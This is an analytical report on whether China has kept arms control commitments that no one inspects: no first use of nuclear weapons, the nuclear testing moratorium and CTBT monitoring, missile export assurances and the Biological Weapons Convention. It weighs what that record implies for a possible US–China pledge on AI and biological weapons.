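# China's record on arms control commitments that no one inspects, and what it implies for a US–China pledge on AI and biological weapons

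## What an uninspected commitment is and how to judge whether it was kept

Since 1964 China has made several arms control promises that no inspector has the right to check: never to use nuclear weapons first, to stop testing them, not to export certain missiles, and to keep no biological weapons. It may be asked to join the United States in another, a pledge that neither country will use AI to make biological weapons or let its AI systems help anyone else make them. Such a pledge could in principle come out of talks on managing AI misuse. The two governments were planning such talks in November 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The leaders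 did agree that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but even that appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If Beijing signed a pledge on AI and biological weapons with no inspections, an American official would have to judge its worth by China's record on earlier promises. Those promises are a fair comparison because no one inspected them either, but that also makes it hard to find out whether China kept them.

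In this report, an uninspected commitment is a promise by a state that no agreed inspection or exchange of data can check. Outsiders have to rely on open sources and on their own satellites, seismic sensors and other intelligence, which arms control specialists call national technical means. The treaty banning chemical weapons, by contrast, has an organisation with inspectors. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports 701 inspections on Chinese soil by the end of 2024. No such inspection system exists for the promises listed above.

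Some uninspected commitments are unilateral declarations, in which a government publicly announces a policy and gets nothing specific in return. Others are bilateral assurances, which one government gives another, usually as part of a bargain, so the recipient has a reason to watch and complain. Still others are treaty duties without inspection, in which states agree to a legal ban but include no way to check compliance.

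Whether a commitment is legally binding does not determine whether anyone inspects it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is legally binding but has no inspectors, while the Vienna Document, a politically binding set of rules on military activity in Europe, provides for inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual assessment of how states keep such commitments, uses "compliance" and "violation" only for legally binding agreements. For politically binding commitments, which governments undertake only as policy, it uses "adherence" and notes that international law does not enforce them. In the United States, the Senate considers treaties, but commitments that are not legally binding may need no Senate action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.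 A president can therefore make a political pledge quickly, and a successor can drop it about as quickly.

### The four commitments

China's oldest uninspected commitment is no first use (NFU). After its first nuclear explosion, on 16 October 1964, Beijing declared that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *China's Nuclear Thinking*). The pledge is unilateral and addressed to the whole world. Satellites can count missile silos, but no sensor can detect whether China intends to keep the pledge, and only a war would test it.

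China publicly announced a halt to nuclear testing from 30 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) that September. The halt is voluntary because the treaty is not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Seismic stations abroad can detect a large explosion, but the treaty's additional tools for detecting smaller ones become available only when it enters into force, according to Robert Floyd, the head of its preparatory organisation, whose remarks to reporters were carried by the broadcaster KION.

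China gave its missile-export assurances to Washington. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002), a brief for the US Congress, dates them to 1991–92, October 1994 and November 2000. They concern the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines among supplier states for exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American intelligence did most of the monitoring of China's compliance.

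China joined the BWC in 1984, so it has a legal duty to every other member not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Members fill in yearly forms, known as confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, defence research and past programmes, but no inspector checks the answers. This is probably the hardest of the four commitments to check, because work on a weapon can look much like work on a vaccine.

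### Four questions and four verdicts

For each case, we need to establish exactly what China promised, how Beijing interprets the promise, what China then did, and what outsiders were able to see.

The first thing to check is the wording, because disputes that seem to be about honesty often start there. The MTCR has two parts: the Guidelines, a common export policy, and the Annex, the list of goods it covers. Kan records that the State Department argued at one point that China had accepted the Guidelines but not the Annex, and at another that China had indicated it would follow both. A promise this unclear left Chinese exporters room to choose which version to follow.

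Judging conduct also requires deciding whose conduct counts. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan ring magnets, a part for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. China's leaders insisted that they had not known. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level had probably approved the sale, while the Commerce and Treasury departments thought there was no solid proof. The sale could have been a breach by China or by a company that China failed to control. The distinction matters to anyone trying to predict whether Beijing will keep its word, even though it makes no difference to a buyer in Pakistan.

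As for what outsiders could see, a clean record earns China credit only to the extent that a breach would have shown.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. "Kept" means China's conduct fitted the promise on any reasonable reading, and outsiders would probably have noticed if it hadn't. "Broken" means the conduct contradicts the promise even as Beijing reads it. "Kept on Beijing's reading but not on the other party's" means the two sides largely agree on what China did but disagree on what the promise means. "Cannot be known" means outsiders cannot establish what China did.

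In an invented example of a disagreement about words, Country A promises Country B that it will not "station troops" on a disputed island. A year later, B's satellites photograph a new barracks, an armoured vehicle park and four hundred men in uniform. A admits all of it, but says that the men are coast guards rather than troops, and that they aren't stationed there because each unit goes home after ninety days. B feels cheated, and most neutral observers would sympathise. But A may have meant exactly this when it signed, and B could have asked for a definition and didn't. Sharper photographs would not settle the dispute, because A already admits what is on the island.

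The State Department uses the category "concern" when officials have reason to suspect a breach but have not reached a determination. The category covers both doubt about the facts and doubt about the law. This report uses separate verdicts for the two, because doubt about the facts calls for better sensors and doubt about the law calls for better drafting. Each verdict applies to a particular clause and period, so a single promise can receive several.

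### Who supplies the evidence

Much of what the public knows about alleged Chinese breaches comes from the American government, whose most formal account of them is the compliance report. The State Department drafts it from facts supplied by the intelligence agencies, consults the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and needs the director of national intelligence to agree. The drafters weigh intelligence, open sources, diplomatic exchanges and whatever the accused country has told them. The process is serious, and distinguishing a "violation" from a "concern" imposes some discipline on the drafters.

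The State Department's compliance report is still evidence from an interested party. In the 2025 edition, the United States finds itself in compliance with all its obligations. Some findings about other countries appear only in secret annexes, so readers often get a conclusion without the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* makes this complaint about an edition from the first Trump administration, which was itself withdrawing from arms control agreements at the time. Coverage also changes between editions. On biological weapons, the 2018 edition covered only Russia, and the 2019 edition added profiles of other countries, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

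When the unclassified US compliance report doesn't mention a violation, that is only weak evidence that China complied. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. No American official had made so direct an accusation before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*; the 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns". The April 2025 report did not mention a Chinese test, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, though it repeated accusations that Russia had tested. Outsiders can't tell whether the analysts reached their finding later, the finding was in a classified annex, or the politics had changed.

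Although an administration at odds with Beijing has a motive to accuse it of a violation, one that wants a deal has a motive to delay the finding. In September 1999 the CIA stated publicly that Pakistan had Chinese M-11 missiles, a type that exceeds the MTCR limits. Five days later the State Department said that it required a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet determined that the heavier class of sanctions was warranted. The Clinton administration made that determination in November 2000, on the day Beijing issued its new missile pledge, and waived the sanctions in return for the pledge. These dates, which Kan provides, suggest that diplomacy determined the timing, though Kan does not draw that conclusion.

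Beijing gives its own account through its diplomats and white papers. The white paper of 27 November 2025 is its first on arms control since 2005. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes it as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about twenty years. The white paper covers nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, outer space, cyberspace and military AI, and its annexes list the treaties China has joined and its export control laws. Much of it is a complaint about "a certain country", plainly the United States. It appeared less than four weeks after Trump accused China on American television of secret nuclear testing.

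The white paper is the best source on how Beijing interprets its promises, but it is much weaker evidence of China's conduct. In it, Beijing asserts that China has always been committed to no first use, has always honoured the testing moratorium, fulfils the BWC "fully and rigorously" and submits its declarations on time. It admits no lapses. China's ambassador similarly said in Geneva after DiNanno's speech that China has "always adhered" to the testing moratorium (Tribune Chronicle, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Such general denials give outsiders nothing to check. The white paper's omission of China's missile assurances to Washington is more informative. It mentions only that China "maintains contacts" with the MTCR and similar groups.

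Independent analysts fill some of the gap. In 2021, researchers using open sources identified the large expansion of China's nuclear forces, years before Beijing published anything that touched on it (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). These analysts have leanings too. Many work for organisations that promote arms control, which may make them slow to believe an accusation that could sink a treaty. Chinese scholars often explain official reasoning better than officials do, but they have careers to protect. Independent accounts are also sometimes less independent than they look. A good part of Kan's record of Chinese exports rests on newspaper reports of leaked American intelligence, so several articles may go back to one CIA paper.

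Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. If the State Department would like to accuse China of a violation but reports only a "concern", its proof is probably weak.

### Beijing's doctrine on transparency and inspection

In the white paper, Beijing says nuclear transparency should serve mutual trust, take account of each country's security, and remain voluntary. It argues that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical significance at present, and it describes no first use as "the most practical measure of transparency". Beijing thus treats the pledge itself as a form of disclosure, while an American verifier would see it as a claim that needs checking.

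Secrecy can help a small arsenal deter an attack. A state that means only to retaliate needs enough weapons to survive a first strike, and an opponent that has to guess how many there are and where they are can't be confident of destroying them all. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *What is nuclear order?* that China has traditionally kept its arsenal small and its transparency low to strengthen deterrence. He grants that Western countries speculate about Chinese intentions as a result, and he partly blames Washington, which has never promised to leave China's retaliatory forces alone. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, goes further, arguing that if China gave up its secrecy, that could be a sign it was moving away from a defensive posture.

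One objection is that a government can change its intentions quickly, while silos and warheads take years to build, so an anxious neighbour will always prefer to count the weapons. Another is that secrecy protects a small force more plausibly than a large one, so the argument for secrecy weakens as China's arsenal grows. Similarly, Rust cites a Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who expects that Beijing may become more willing to join measures to reduce nuclear risk as it grows surer that its weapons would survive an attack.

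Beijing also says that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, the United States and Russia, have a "special and primary" responsibility to make deep cuts, and that the other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe". This position concerns disarmament, and the white paper nowhere says that the strongest powers also owe transparency first. At most, that follows indirectly, because the early cuts are supposed to be verifiable and the first inspectors would therefore go to American and Russian bases. Liang regards the whole disarmament formula as a long-standing excuse for avoiding serious negotiation.

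None of this means that China rejects inspection in general. In the same document, Beijing calls for a legally binding protocol to the BWC with "an effective verification mechanism", and for an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Such support requires little of China as long as no such agreement is close. The chemical inspections required more. By Beijing's count, 508 of the 701 were at civilian industrial plants, under a treaty that subjects every member to the same rules.

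## The pledge never to use nuclear weapons first

China announced its first nuclear explosion and its no-first-use pledge in the same document, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). Much of the statement is an attack on American "nuclear blackmail". The pledge takes up one sentence, in which China rules out first use "at any time and under any circumstances". It makes no exception for any opponent, territory or provocation. It covers only use, so it does not rule out nuclear threats.

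China has separately promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that do not have them or against nuclear-weapon-free zones, which are regions whose governments have agreed by treaty to keep such weapons out. This assurance is stricter than no first use. If the United States attacked China with nuclear weapons, no first use would no longer restrain China, but the assurance would still forbid a nuclear strike on Japan.

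China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) says that China promised on 16 October 1964 both not to use nuclear weapons first and not to use them against non-nuclear countries. The Chinese Government's statement of that day contains only the first promise. It also proposed a world summit at which all the nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons against non-nuclear countries or each other. China's own assurance to non-nuclear countries appears in later texts, including one reproduced in Export Law Blog's *Security Assurances*. The Chinese Government's *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995) lists that assurance separately from no first use. The wrong date does little harm, but it is a reason to check Beijing's claims of unbroken consistency against the documents.

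China has also never said publicly whether the assurance covers American allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, according to *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024). Beijing calls the assurance unconditional, which suggests that it covers them. But *Security Assurances* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks for "in-depth discussions on the rights and obligations" of these countries in connection with a future treaty on the subject, and that request could be the beginning of a condition.

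Asia Times (2025) confused the two promises in an article on the November 2025 white paper. It quoted the words about non-nuclear states as though they defined no first use, and wrongly concluded that Beijing was "effectively excluding the US" from the pledge. In the full sentence, China's State Council Information Office first commits China to "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances" and then addresses non-nuclear states. The first commitment is not limited to particular countries, so it covers the United States. Elsewhere in the white paper, Beijing names the United States as one of the countries with which it wants a mutual no-first-use agreement. Only the assurance to non-nuclear states excludes the United States, because it has nuclear weapons.

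### What could make the pledge believable

Inspectors could not verify a no-first-use pledge even with access to every Chinese bunker, because a future leader could decide to break it, and a warhead meant for retaliation would work just as well in a first strike. Song Minghang, a Chinese graduate student, argued in a 2022 thesis that such a pledge can never be fully credible, because any country facing destruction would drop its doctrine and do what it had to. Cheng (2025) cites the thesis in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

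Outsiders can, however, ask whether China builds and runs its forces in a way that would suit a first strike. Four practices have made the pledge more believable.

A nuclear first strike makes most military sense if it destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them. China, with about 200 warheads, could not have done that to an opponent with several thousand.

For decades, China also stored its warheads at central sites, apart from its missiles, and missile units would have had to collect and fit them before a launch. Mount, of the Federation of American Scientists, calls this a "costly signal" because it made the force slower and easier to destroy. A government that planned to strike first would have little reason to accept those disadvantages.

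Low alert works in a similar way. In an April 2026 report to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Beijing wrote that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, raise it on orders from the Central Military Commission when the country is under nuclear threat, and strike back after a nuclear attack.

Finally, a leader who is confident that enough missiles would survive an attack does not have to launch first. For this reason, China has long hidden mobile launchers in tunnels in the mountains.

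The last practice can undermine the other three. More launchers, more warheads and a faster launch all help a force survive, but they would also help a country that wanted to strike first, so new silos that reassure Chinese planners can alarm American ones.

The training of Chinese missile units is also consistent with the pledge. They practise launches that assume an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and even rehearse operating under radioactive contamination, according to work by the analyst Tong Zhao that Cheng cites. Crews trained this way could also carry out a first strike, but Cheng found no evidence of exercises built around one.

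### The disputed readings

Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he could "drive a truck through" the pledge. Doubts like his mix the worry that China could use nuclear weapons and still claim to have kept its word with the worry that it would break the pledge under enough pressure.

Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack destroys its nuclear launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a yearly survey by the Federation of American Scientists. American missiles could destroy such launchers during a war over Taiwan, perhaps unintentionally. China's DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker aiming at conventionally armed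 missiles might hit nuclear-armed ones.

A nuclear response to a conventional attack would contradict the pledge, because China would be the first to use nuclear weapons and the pledge applies "under any circumstances." In public, Beijing keeps repeating that wording without adding an exception. The debate inside China also suggests that there isn't one. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, has explained that fear of conventional strikes on the nuclear force is one reason some people in China oppose no first use. They would hardly need to oppose it on that ground if they thought it already made an exception for such strikes. Still, the private remarks may be a better guide than the public text to what China would do in a war.

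Mount reports that American experts also doubt China would keep the pledge if foreign forces occupied territory that China claims. Beijing regards Taiwan as a Chinese province, so it could argue that a nuclear explosion there would not be use against another country. The wording of the 1964 pledge does not support this argument, because it rules out first use without saying against whom. But the treaty that Beijing proposed in 2024 would ban first use "against another State Party", which in Beijing's view Taiwan could never be. First use on Taiwan would therefore break China's existing pledge but might not breach the proposed treaty, unless it hit American forces.

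Some Chinese writers flatly deny that China would abandon the pledge in a war over Taiwan. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired major general, supports the pledge but reports that its Chinese critics complain it would "put China in a very passive position" in such a war, so they evidently think it would apply. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. This is a forecast of China breaking the pledge, and it doesn't depend on any special reading of the pledge's wording.

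Launch on warning means firing when satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, before any of them explode. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards this posture, which Chinese sources call "early warning counterstrike". If the incoming missiles really are nuclear, the enemy has, on any ordinary understanding, used nuclear weapons first. So launch on warning only narrows the pledge, by removing the assurance that China would wait until it had been hit. Beijing's phrase about a country that "suffers a nuclear attack" seems to promise that it would wait.

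The main danger is that China could launch by mistake. If the alarm were false, or the missiles carried conventional warheads, China would use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating. Hans Kristensen, the Federation survey's lead author, has estimated that they would have only a couple of minutes to think. Cheng points out that how great the danger is depends on choices outsiders can't see: whether China requires confirmation from more than one kind of sensor, whether only the top leadership can give the order, and whether the force could still wait for the first explosion.

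Beijing has not confirmed that it would launch on warning. In the white paper, it lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is improving, and says they are meant to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States and Russia can also launch on warning, and that both insist this is stabilising. Washington is therefore badly placed to treat the posture as proof of aggressive intent.

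The Chinese military text most often quoted on this question is *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 work on the missile force that is now the Rocket Force. It recommends nuclear threats in a list of situations for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear and energy facilities, attacks on major cities, an invasion and a threat to the regime. But it also reaffirms no first use and tells commanders to follow the highest leadership. Cheng reads it as an attempt to make the policy more ambiguous without giving it up, and the analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks it may be a bluff meant to deter conventional attacks.

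Such threats would narrow the pledge without contradicting it, because the pledge covers only use. But they would seriously damage it, since a threat to use nuclear weapons first works only if the enemy believes that China might break its word. Threatening Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, would also break China's assurance to non-nuclear states outright.

A military text is not government policy, and Chinese defenders of no first use say their side is winning the argument. Pan admits that calls to abandon the pledge became popular with the public and some members of the armed forces, but describes them as a minority view. In 2013, Beijing left the pledge out of a defence white paper. Yao, another defender of the pledge, attributed the omission to the paper's new format and said the paper still described the missile force's job as deterring nuclear attack and retaliating. Later white papers,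 including those of 2019 and 2025, state the pledge clearly, so she seems to have been right.

### How the supporting practices have changed

In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 620 warheads, roughly three times as many. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile was in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and that production was slower than in earlier years, but it still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Recent editions of the Pentagon's report omit an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile.

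These figures are less certain than they look. Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce the Pentagon's total from the missiles they can see unless they assign as many as 160 warheads to China's new silos. American forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too high. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, complained that China had outpaced every estimate.

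In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues that the Pentagon's estimate is still too low. He says China can't be filling silos with nuclear missiles while making warheads more slowly. He has a point that the numbers are hard to reconcile, though China could be arming the missiles with warheads it made earlier, or leaving some without any. He attributes the Pentagon's figures to Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis or both, but offers no direct evidence of either.

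The silos are the most visible change. Since March 2020 China has been building three large fields of them in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Thirty more, for an older type of missile, are under construction in mountains farther south and east. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 desert silos with intercontinental missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. A satellite may not have been overhead at the right time, so this doesn't refute the Pentagon, but it leaves the claim dependent on American intelligence that outsiders can't check.

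A silo with a missile in it may also hold no nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China still stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, many of them in a central facility in the Qinling mountains. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that about 24 warheads were mounted on missiles. Some American officials say that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but no one has confirmed this. Xi has purged commanders of the Rocket Force, so he would probably be reluctant to give the force warheads in peacetime. But China has built or is building underground sites at Yumen and Hami that could store warheads locally, which would shorten the time needed to arm the missiles.

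China's nuclear forces have also become readier to launch. The Pentagon says that part of the force is now on heightened alert and that units practise being ready to launch quickly. It says China probably had five early warning satellites by early 2025, along with large ground radars. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest report disclosed a December 2024 test in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon also believes China is probably pursuing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. These worry no-first-use sceptics more than the big missiles do, because small weapons are easier to imagine using in a limited war.

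Beijing has neither denied the silo fields nor properly acknowledged them. It insists it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" needed for national security, but it has never said how large that minimum is, so no increase would clearly break the assurance. Beijing still describes the force as "lean and effective" in the white paper, a traditional phrase that Rust takes as a sign that policy has stayed the same while the arsenal has grown.

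The best argument that the build-up shows China is preparing to abandon the pledge comes from the pledge's own defenders. Pan wrote in 2018 that, to give up no first use, China "would need to greatly expand its nuclear arsenal", and it has since done so. The expansion doesn't prove that the policy will change, as Mount acknowledges, but China's arsenal is no longer small enough to count as evidence that China means to keep the pledge.

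There is a good case that China's buildup is consistent with its pledge. A country that fears an American first strike, and American missile defences that could stop its surviving missiles, has reason to build more missiles even if it only means to retaliate. The desert silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and an attacker would have to target hundreds of silos without knowing which held missiles. With about 620 warheads, China still couldn't disarm the United States. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders calmer in a crisis, because they would worry less about losing it.

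On balance, the build-up fits an effort to protect China's ability to retaliate better than a plan to strike first. But it has also removed a physical obstacle to striking first. China would have found it hard to achieve any military purpose by using nuclear weapons first in 2010, and will find it easier by 2030, whatever its leaders intend today.

### A treaty among the nuclear powers

China has long wanted the other nuclear powers to make the same promise. It sent a draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France in January 1994, and later that year China and Russia declared they would not use nuclear weapons first against each other. In July 2024 China presented a new set of draft elements at an NPT meeting and said it would accept a political statement if a treaty was not possible.

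The elements would commit each party not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party, at any time and under any circumstances. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations. A party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The elements do not provide for inspection or data exchange, and they set no notice period for withdrawal.

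The withdrawal clause matters more here than in most treaties. A government would be tempted to use nuclear weapons first when it believed its supreme interests were in danger, and that is when the treaty would let it withdraw lawfully. China's unilateral 1964 pledge has no such clause, so in that respect it is stronger on paper than the treaty that would replace it.

Critics suspect that the proposal is a diversion from China's own build-up. Beijing would give up nothing new, since it has already made the promise, while Washington would give up an option that its allies value. Washington has refused for years. The Obama administration worried in 2010 that it might need the threat of first use to deter a North Korean invasion of the South, and when the Biden administration consulted allies, they broadly opposed no first use, including in Asia. Because Washington is sure to reject the proposal,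 Beijing can look responsible without having to discuss how many warheads it has. Benjamin Hautecouverture, a French analyst whose work Asia Times summarises, describes no first use as partly a diplomatic tool for winning over non-aligned countries. The Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control talks.

The simplest version of this charge, that China invented the proposal to distract attention from its silo fields, cannot be right, because China made the proposal in 1994, a quarter of a century before it began building them. A country that intends never to strike first would also gain a good deal if its strongest opponent made the same promise and meant it. Beijing can be sincere about the proposal and still find it convenient that the discussion is about intentions.

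A fair way to test the charge that China's pledge is a diversion would be to accept the discussion and widen it. Mount argues that it matters more to "do" no first use than to declare it, and that talks about it could help each government understand the other's nuclear doctrine. American negotiators could ask what China does with its warheads in peacetime, or how it would tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one. If Beijing would discuss only the declaration, the charge would look much stronger.

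### What sixty years of non-use can show

Beijing cites its record as evidence of good faith. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has never used one in war. But no other country has used one in war since 1945, including the United States, which has always declined to promise no first use, and Russia, which dropped its own pledge in 1993.

A rough calculation shows that China's record of non-use is only weak evidence that it means its pledge. An official might start out thinking that China is as likely to mean it as not. If China means it, the chance of seeing no first use so far is close to 100 per cent. If China doesn't mean it, the behaviour of the other nuclear powers suggests the chance is still very high, say 95 per cent. After more than sixty years of non-use, the official should be about 51 per cent confident that China means it, up from 50.

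Since 1964, China has never been losing a major war in which using nuclear weapons might have saved it. Its record would be much stronger evidence if it had been in that position and held back. The decades in which China stored its warheads separately and kept its arsenal small are better evidence, because these choices put China at a disadvantage and a government planning to strike first would probably have behaved differently. They support the view that earlier leaders meant what they said, but they are weaker evidence about Xi, under whom most of the arsenal's expansion has taken place.

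China has kept the pledge so far. It has not used nuclear weapons first, and the world would have noticed if it had. Even with inspections, no one could know whether China would keep the pledge in a war that threatened the Party's survival. Cheng concludes that China still adheres to the policy in doctrine and in practice, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat. That seems right, and it makes the pledge a reasonable guide to Chinese behaviour in peacetime and in most crises. American war planners give it no weight because they have to prepare for the worst crisis.

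## The halt to nuclear testing under a treaty not in force

China carried out its 45th nuclear test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day, and signed the CTBT on 24 September, when the treaty opened for signature. The United States, which had stopped in 1992 after 1,054 tests, signed the same day. China has announced no test since.

Outsiders can monitor a test ban more easily than a no-first-use pledge. China could break the ban in peacetime, and foreign seismologists would detect a large underground explosion within hours. A very small explosion can still be useful to a weapons designer, but from several hundred kilometres away it can look like a minor earthquake. The explosion that Washington accuses China of setting off in 2020 would have been about that size.

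### What China owes before the treaty takes effect

In 1996 China declared a moratorium on nuclear testing and signed the CTBT. By itself, the moratorium is a statement of policy that China could lawfully end at any time. Signing the treaty added a weak legal duty. The treaty's ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" has no legal force until the treaty takes effect. In the meantime, a rule set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

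A full-scale nuclear test would plainly defeat the purpose of a test ban. A lawyer might argue that one explosion of a few tonnes would not, but Beijing has never made this argument and denies that it has tested. A signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose also lapses once it makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That arguably loosened Washington's duty, but China has made no such announcement.

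The CTBT takes effect only when 44 listed states, which have nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, have all ratified it. Kommersant counts 35 that have. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. China's ratification alone therefore would not bring the treaty into force.

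On-site inspections can begin only once the treaty enters into force. A member that suspected a test could then ask for an international team to search the area, and the team could go in if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. The preparatory organisation in Vienna already trains for such inspections. Its head, Robert Floyd, described an exercise in Namibia to the Russian journalist Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, some as inspectors and others as the state under inspection. For now, inspectors can go to Lop Nur, China's test site in the north-western region of Xinjiang, only if China invites them.

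### What the monitoring network can see

The treaty's monitoring network, by contrast, already works. Floyd said it had more than 90 per cent of its planned 337 facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The data go to Vienna, and all 188 signatories can use them. Some of the stations are in China. The testing halt is a partial exception among uninspected commitments, because other states have access to data that can reveal a large breach.

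Floyd's organisation says the network can detect nuclear explosions with a yield of about 500 tonnes or more, meaning they release at least as much energy as that weight of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tonnes. The network can often detect smaller explosions near old test sites, where seismologists can compare a faint new signal with recordings of past explosions. Two experts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, whose work the Arms Control Association cites, think this method could lower the detection limit to a few tonnes or less.

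After detecting a signal, analysts still have to find where it came from and decide whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and sends out mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces stronger shear waves. The difference is easy to see in a clear recording, but may not be in a faint one from a single station. Seismic waves also cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Radioactive gas could show that it was nuclear, but a deep, well-sealed test may leak very little of it.

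A state can also muffle a nuclear test by setting off the device in the middle of a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A device buried in ordinary rock crushes and pushes the material around it, which sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a cavity, the pressure spreads out and is much lower when it reaches the walls, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The best result on record, in an American salt cavity, made a test look about 70 times smaller than it was, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. The Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock.

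*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But the Arms Control Association says China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. If China used the same kind of ground again, the lower decoupling factors apply.

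### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to very small tests, but each preferred a different limit. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers later agreed. Because the treaty contains no definition, the zero-yield reading rests on what governments said during and after the talks.

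Under this reading, the treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Physicists call the material subcritical if each split causes on average fewer than one more, so that the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each causes more than one, so that it grows. The United States still blows up small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada, but says it keeps them subcritical, which the treaty permits.

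China accepted this standard, at least in outline. Its negotiator, Sha Zukang, told the Geneva conference in 1996 that the treaty would prohibit any nuclear weapon test explosion, however small. In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, acknowledged that all five recognised nuclear powers had agreed to ban explosions with a self-sustaining reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). His acknowledgement is good evidence because he made it while attacking the treaty. Beijing has not responded to the American charges by claiming that small tests are lawful.

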